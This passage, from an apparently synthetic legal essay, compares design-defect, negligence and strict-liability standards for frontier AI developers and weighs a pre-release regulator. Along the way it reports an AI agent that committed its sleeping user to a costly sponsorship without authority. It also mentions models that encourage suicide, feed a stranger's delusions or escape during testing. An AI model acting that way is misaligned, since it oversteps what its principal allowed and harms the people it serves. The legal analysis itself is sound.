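By the time of a trial, the disaster has happened, which is evidence about the risk. If it happened in the model's first year, the same jurors should be more than 98% confident in the higher figure. But the developer didn't have this evidence at release, and most courts judge a design by what the developer could have known then, so jurors would have to set aside the most informative fact they have. A regulator deciding before release wouldn't face this problem, but it would have only the original 60–40 split to go on.

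### The hosted model under consumer expectations

If a court uses only the consumer expectations test, it does not weigh the probability of harm or the cost of filters, and the result depends mostly on whose expectations count.

The victim loses if the court considers the expectations of the criminal, who got what he expected. Considering ordinary customers' expectations doesn't help her much either, since the model may have worked well for them. Ramakrishnan argues that courts in such cases should consider the injured person's expectations instead. The victim presumably expects a public chatbot not to help anyone cause a $100 billion loss, so she would win, even if filters cost far more than the harm they prevented.

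The same model could therefore be found defective almost always or almost never, depending on a choice unrelated to the available safeguards. In California, the issue might not arise under *Soule*, because few people have everyday experience of AI-assisted catastrophes.

### Where a real probability could come from

To get a yearly probability from capability tests, someone has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how many would succeed with the model's help, and how many would have succeeded anyway.

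Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did this for individuals or very small groups who start an epidemic. He considered future AI that lets an additional 10% of people with science or engineering degrees make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. He estimated that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%. This would add about 12,000 deaths a year on average, a loss equivalent to roughly $100 billion.

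That is an average of $100 billion a year, or 10,000 times the expected loss in the invented case. At that level, practically any safeguard that works would be worth its cost. But Righetti's 90% range for the higher probability ran from 0.15% to 13%. His figures also describe AI in general, at a capability level that current models may or may not have reached, so a court would still have to work out one model's share.

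A better capability test can leave much of the uncertainty in place. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Respondents then learned that AI hadn't significantly helped beginners in the biology laboratory trial. Most had expected it to help much more, yet the median fell only to 0.2%.

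The forecasters also considered a hypothetical trial in which AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk roughly doubled, to 0.7%. In their judgment, then, a large change in measured capability can lead to a much smaller change in risk.

Hacking has more data, but the estimates still rely heavily on judgment. Anterola and colleagues multiplied the number of attacks by their success rate and the harm from each success. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year, mostly from common crimes such as phishing. They chose many of the inputs themselves and counted no benefit to defenders. If AI-assisted defense prevented three-quarters of the harm from common attacks, the total would fall to about $31 billion. They concluded that the evidence on biological attacks was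 too weak to support a number.

### Deciding without a probability

One way to avoid this problem is to set a capability threshold that triggers safeguards no matter how likely an attack is. Anterola and colleagues propose one based on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A model would reach the lowest threshold if it completed the whole attack within a fixed computing budget. No model did so before 2026, when GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues argue that this threshold would make sense even if their dollar estimates were wrong.

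A threshold is easier to check than a probability, but it can miss a dangerous model that happens to fail every attempt during testing. It can also lead to the wrong safeguard. If developers had to remove the capability from every model that reached the threshold, the developer of the hypothetical hosted model would spend $12 million to prevent at most $2 million of expected loss.

Lawmakers could instead require the best safeguards already in use at leading developers. Such a rule would apply to all competitors, but best practice for one kind of release can be useless for another. The open-weight developer would spend $4 million on filters that prevent $1 million of expected loss, and could then say it had complied. If the leading developers are all lax, the rule would also make their inadequate safeguards the legal standard.

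A third option is to require safeguards unless the developer proves that the risk is low enough. The hosted model's developer would have to prove a yearly chance of disaster below 1 in 20,000. A clean record can't prove this in practice, since 95% confidence would take about 60,000 model-years without a disaster. The developer would therefore have to add the filters, which is the right result in this case. But the open-weight developer couldn't prove a chance below 1 in 7,500 either. It would have to remove the capability even if the true chance were one in a million, spending $12 million a year to prevent an expected loss of $90,000 a year.

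A more modest rule would require developers to calculate the break-even probability for each major safeguard they leave out, and to publish it before release with their own estimate of the risk. Deciding whether a risk exceeds 1 in 20,000 is easier than deciding what it is. In the hypothetical trial with the fivefold improvement, the forecasters' median annual risk estimate rose by 0.4 percentage points, or 1 in 250. Even if 50 similar models shared that increase equally, each would add 1 in 12,500. That would justify filters on the hosted model, but not removal from the open-weight one.

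Current practice falls short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% on whether it states the risk it would accept as a probability multiplied by a severity. Developers would also have an incentive under the rule to choose an estimate just below the break-even point, so an outside reviewer should be suspicious if a company that would have to act at a risk of 1 in 7,500 reports a risk of 1 in 10,000.

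## Would negligence or strict liability work better than a design test?

The developer of the hypothetical hosted and open-weight models had released them, but a developer can also be careless with a model it never releases, or in ways that have little to do with the model itself. Ramakrishnan would therefore make ordinary negligence the main basis for suing frontier developers, with product liability as an addition at most. Catherine Sharkey prefers product liability, and Gabriel Weil prefers strict liability.

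In many states an injured person can claim both negligence and defective design in the same suit, so the choice matters most to legislators who want to write one standard into a statute.

### Models that nobody sold

Product liability covers only products that businesses sell or distribute commercially. Ramakrishnan gives several examples of carelessness that it would miss or might miss:

- Stolen weights. A developer guards its model badly, and an insider steals the model and uses it to kill people.
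- Private testing. A developer considers a model too dangerous to release but gives a copy to an outside tester without vetting the tester. A malicious insider there steals and misuses it.
- Internal use. A developer keeps a model for itself and has it promote the company's chatbots on message boards. The model endorses a stranger's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the stranger attacks his brother.
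- Open release without a commercial motive. A developer gives away a model's weights after too little testing. A teenager downloads the model, which persuades him to harm himself.

The last gap may be small in practice. Companies often publish weights for commercial reasons, and under the Restatement, giving a product away to promote other business can count as commercial distribution.

Negligence can cover all four examples because the ordinary duty of care doesn't depend on a sale. Judges sometimes make exceptions to that duty when a criminal caused the harm, but they do so less readily when the criminal stole something very dangerous. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's supreme court held that a laboratory with anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing the anthrax and using it to kill.

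Courts could close the gaps by stretching the meaning of "distribution", but product liability applies to everyone in the chain of distribution. If it covered free releases, a hobbyist who built a free app on a defective open-weight model could be liable along with the model's developer.

A statute could avoid this by covering models from the start of training. The design test still wouldn't help prevent theft of model weights, because that depends on the developer's security rather than the model's design.

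### Product and process

Even after a commercial release, the fault may lie with people. Suppose a developer's software flags suspicious activity for employees to review, and one of them overlooks a cyberattack in progress. Ramakrishnan argues that the model isn't defective in this case, because no change to its design would have made the employee more attentive.

The two parts also depend on each other. A few reviewers may be enough if the software catches nearly everything, but a company with worse software needs more of them. Jurors in a negligence claim can judge the software and the staff together, while in a design claim they would have to separate the two. They might also have to decide whether the monitoring software was part of the product, which could depend on how the company had connected its systems.

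Sharkey replies that plaintiffs can cite how a developer cleaned the training data, chose the training settings, or tested the model. This works well for choices that shape the model, but not for an employee's inattention.

Sharkey also sees the focus on products as an advantage. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she describes developers' practices as often opaque and argues that courts should concentrate on defects in what developers sell. Bryan Choi, another law professor, takes the opposite view. In *Shifting the focus of AI liability from the systems to the builders* (2024), he calls for legal scrutiny of the people who create and manage AI systems. He worries that product liability leads courts to examine a system as an object and neglect the human processes behind it.

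Negligence is harder to prove than a design defect. Anyone can test a public chatbot, so a victim may be able to demonstrate a design flaw before she sues. But she can't find out how many people were reviewing flagged conversations on the night of the harm until a court orders the company to tell her. That difficulty is a poor reason to leave the reviewers out of the case.

Bringing both claims mostly solves the problem, though Ramakrishnan fears that the design claim will dominate. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that jurors couldn't find both that a car's design was free of defects and that General Motors had designed it negligently. But that ruling was about negligent design, and its logic doesn't obviously extend to a claim that a developer badly monitored a well-designed model.

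### Customers and bystanders

Ramakrishnan's third objection is that product liability grew out of consumer protection and still gives customers special attention. He imagines a developer deciding whether to train an open-weight model so that it won't help anyone start a pandemic. The training would also make the model less useful for legitimate biology research. Customers who do that research might reasonably prefer the unrestricted model, but everyone else would bear most of the risk.

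This is a serious problem under the consumer expectations test, as the fertilizer case after the Oklahoma City bombing showed. It is less serious under the risk-utility test, because jurors can count harm to anyone. Ramakrishnan replies that judges' thinking about consumers can affect how they apply the risk-utility test, and even how they treat negligence claims. He cites suits against gun makers.

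This is the easiest of his three objections to address, because a statute could tell courts to give bystanders' injuries the same weight as customers' injuries. He agrees that courts could move toward the expectations of people in general, but doubts that they or legislators are eager to.

### The malfunction rule

A weakness of negligence is that the victim has to prove what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan proposes a rule for cases where the model's behavior is itself strong evidence of carelessness. If the behavior was clearly a malfunction, a victim who showed that it injured her could take her case to a jury without an expert or any other evidence of carelessness. The jury could find for her but wouldn't have to. Under a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

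The idea comes from *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the classic English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passerby. The court let him sue without showing what the workers had done, because barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless someone is careless.

Ramakrishnan suggests two definitions of a malfunction. Under the first, a model malfunctions when it does something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person did it, such as stealing. Under the second, it malfunctions when it violates a clear safety expectation of its user or of other people. Geistfeld's competing proposal, in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, would put a malfunction rule inside product liability instead.

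The rule would also help victims who can't find an expert without ties to the industry.

The early cases suggest that plaintiffs will investigate how developers behave even when they can win without doing so. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week so that it could launch a model one day before a Google release. Plaintiffs have reason to look for such evidence because it can lead to punitive damages. This weakens the objection that the public will learn less about developers' behavior if plaintiffs can win without investigating.

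The rule doesn't help when the developer had no duty to prevent the kind of loss the victim suffered. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A negligence claim against the developer would face courts' usual reluctance to compensate purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan would have courts extend the duty of care to some such losses, starting with those caused by agents that commit fraud.

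### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law treats these activities as abnormally dangerous, so someone who does either has to pay for the resulting injuries even after taking every reasonable precaution.

An activity meets the Restatement's test if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when people take reasonable care, and if it isn't in common usage. Weil thinks frontier AI clearly meets the second condition, at least for now, because so few organizations have the necessary computing power. He expects disagreement about the first. Ramakrishnan answers that dangerous models will soon be common, and that courts have generally applied this strict liability rule to users of dangerous things rather than sellers, so it covers someone who blasts with explosives but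 not a gun shop.

To win a negligence claim, a victim usually has to identify a precaution that the developer failed to take. In a July 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil makes his best argument, which is that some harmful behavior will emerge in ways that current science can't predict or prevent, leaving the victim no precaution to identify.

Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Weil's argument therefore weakens the design test more than it weakens negligence, because a victim who must prove a safer alternative will usually lose if there isn't one. Not every state would follow Pennsylvania. In the Gilead case, California's chief justice wanted to require a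 defect for every negligence claim over a manufacturer's product.

### Benefits that developers don't capture

In his main reply to Weil, Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would discourage features that mostly benefit the public. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob someone's cryptocurrency wallet, and another that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. He doubts any court would hold the developer liable merely for releasing such a model.

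Suppose a feature is worth $50 million a year to the public, of which the developer earns $10 million, and misuse that no reasonable precaution would prevent causes $20 million of harm. The public gains $30 million overall. The developer would keep the feature under negligence but remove it under strict liability, because it would have to pay $20 million to earn $10 million.

Weil answers that governments should subsidize beneficial AI directly, for instance through grants, tax credits or prizes. But the developer could collect a general subsidy and still gain $10 million by removing this feature. Only a payment tied to the feature would change the developer's decision, and Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could run such a scheme for thousands of features.

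This reply is strong for ordinary skills such as programming, but weaker for a skill like designing new pathogens if its potential harm is much larger than its public benefit. Strict liability for a short list of such skills would be easier to defend, although the damages from the largest disasters would still exceed what a developer could pay.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil (2024) argues that current law limits punitive damages too much. He would make them more widely available to address disasters that no company could pay for. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes the goal as letting people sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic".

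For example, suppose a flaw in a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million, and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident that costs $50 million. If the developer knew that a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, it would expect to pay an extra $100 million and would have the right incentive to prevent the catastrophe.

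The calculation requires a court to know the 1 in 10,000 figure, and nobody can estimate that kind of number well. The award would also be 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. Larger punitive damages would give developers another reason not to test.

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, opposes relying on tort law at all at this stage. According to *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), he thinks the norms of AI development are too new for existing tort law to work well, and that different rules in each state would hurt small developers. The objection about norms applies mainly to negligence, because jurors deciding what a careful developer would do have little established practice to go on.

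In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability would work under any standard, based on lessons from cybersecurity. Ramakrishnan cites the article as broadly similar to his own view that lawsuits can't be the main way of controlling dangerous capabilities. The comparison with cybersecurity seems apt. An insurer can make companies safer by charging lower premiums to those that take effective precautions, but it has to know which precautions are effective. Fire insurers have long records of similar buildings, while cyber insurers face hackers who change their methods in response to each new defense. Insurers of frontier models would have even less experience to go on.

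### Four situations compared

| Situation | Design test | Negligence with the malfunction rule | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a user's suicide | Works if the court accepts that the chatbot is a product | Works, and the family may not need an expert | Easiest for the family, but a chatbot may not count as abnormally dangerous |
| A criminal misuses a hosted model | Covers a missing filter, but not careless staff | Covers both, though a judge may find no duty | The victim needn't prove fault |
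| A criminal misuses an open-weight model | Weak if the criminal could have removed any safeguard | Jurors can decide whether publishing the weights was reasonable | The victim needn't prove fault, but must still show which model the criminal used |
| An internal model escapes during a test | Doesn't apply, because nobody sold the model | Applies, but may not cover purely financial losses | Applies if running the test counts as abnormally dangerous |

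For the chatbot, the standards differ less than their supporters suggest. A design claim in California and a negligence claim with the stronger malfunction rule would both require the developer to justify itself. A completely general rule of strict liability would go further, perhaps too far. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a lawyer tells a model that he is researching AI liability, asks how it would respond to a depressed person, and uses the information to kill himself. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay even if the model's answers were reasonable.

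Sharkey argues that makers of open-weight models can be responsible for what others later do to those models. She cites *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held that equipment makers could have a duty to warn about asbestos in parts that others added. By analogy, she suggests, the maker of an image generator may have to warn people or add safeguards once it learns that users are retraining it on images of child sexual abuse. The precedent is narrower than her analogy because it was a maritime case about equipment that required the added parts, whereas an image generator works without that retraining.

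Strict liability may fit the case of an escaped model best, because the developer is running the dangerous activity itself, which makes it more like a blaster than a gun seller. Yao notes that California's AB 316 prevents defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a complete defense, so a developer there can't easily blame the model. But the only loss to a victim like Hugging Face might be the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, and strict liability doesn't automatically cover financial losses either.

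Sharkey's position has become more mixed. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would use different standards for different kinds of AI harm. They think courts can often avoid the problem of opaque models by judging whether the developer's conduct or product design was reasonable. The table similarly suggests that negligence applies most broadly, but that the design test is more precise when the complaint is about a particular missing safeguard.

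### A regulator that applies the test before release

A regulator could apply the design test without most of these limits. A statute could give the regulator authority over models that nobody has sold and require it to count everyone's injuries. The regulator wouldn't need a victim who could prove which model an attacker had used.

The review would still have to begin before a developer gives a model internet access or uses it internally, as the Medicare breach showed. The regulator would have to examine security and staffing as well as design. It would then be applying something closer to a general duty of reasonable care, and would choose safeguards by comparing alternatives.

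Drug regulation is the usual model. Sharkey would combine strict safety review before release with lawsuits afterward, as the United States does for medicines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires three phases of human trials, but new risks often appear once a larger and more varied population takes the drug. The Supreme Court has noted that the agency has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs. Lawsuits can reveal hazards the agency missed, and the agency can then change its requirements.

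AI models may need even more attention after release, since people keep finding new ways to use them. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, argues that the FDA should rely less on advance approval and more on continuous monitoring for medical devices that use AI. She also thinks lawsuits can help during the transition to regulation by producing information about risks that nobody yet understands.

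Lawmakers would have to decide whether approval protects a developer from lawsuits. The FDA's full review of a medical device largely shields its maker from state claims. According to The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability*, Sharkey would let a suit proceed if it raised a risk that the agency hadn't considered. Under that approach, if a regulator approved a model's filters against known jailbreaks and a criminal then used a completely new method, the victim could still sue.

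Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes having any such regulator. He argues that agencies can't gather enough detailed information about a fast-moving technology, that large companies tend to capture them, and that their rules become outdated because they are so slow to change. He would instead rely on general law, including tort law, and let judges adapt it case by case.

His point about outdated rules is weaker against a design test than against a list of required safeguards, because the reasonable alternative design changes as better safeguards appear. His point about knowledge is harder to answer. Courts also have trouble judging frontier models, but they can at least study an accident after it happens.

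A regulator would need people who can break a filter, specialists in biology and computer security, and someone who knows what real attackers are trying to do in order to apply the test competently. It would also need staff who can estimate how much a safeguard burdens legitimate users, or it would tend to demand too much. Much of that expertise belongs to people who work at the companies, so a regulator would have to pay well enough to hire some of them away and would need rules for those who still own shares in their former employer.

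It would need at least as much access as the companies' own safety teams:

- the model with and without each safeguard, to measure how much harm the safeguard prevents;
- records of how often each filter blocks harmless requests;
- the training data, to check whether the developer could have filtered it;
- monitoring logs, and the employees who review them;
- models that the developer uses internally and doesn't plan to release.

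Developers would probably resist the last item most, because it would reveal their unreleased work. Without it, the regulator could do nothing about a model that escapes during a test.
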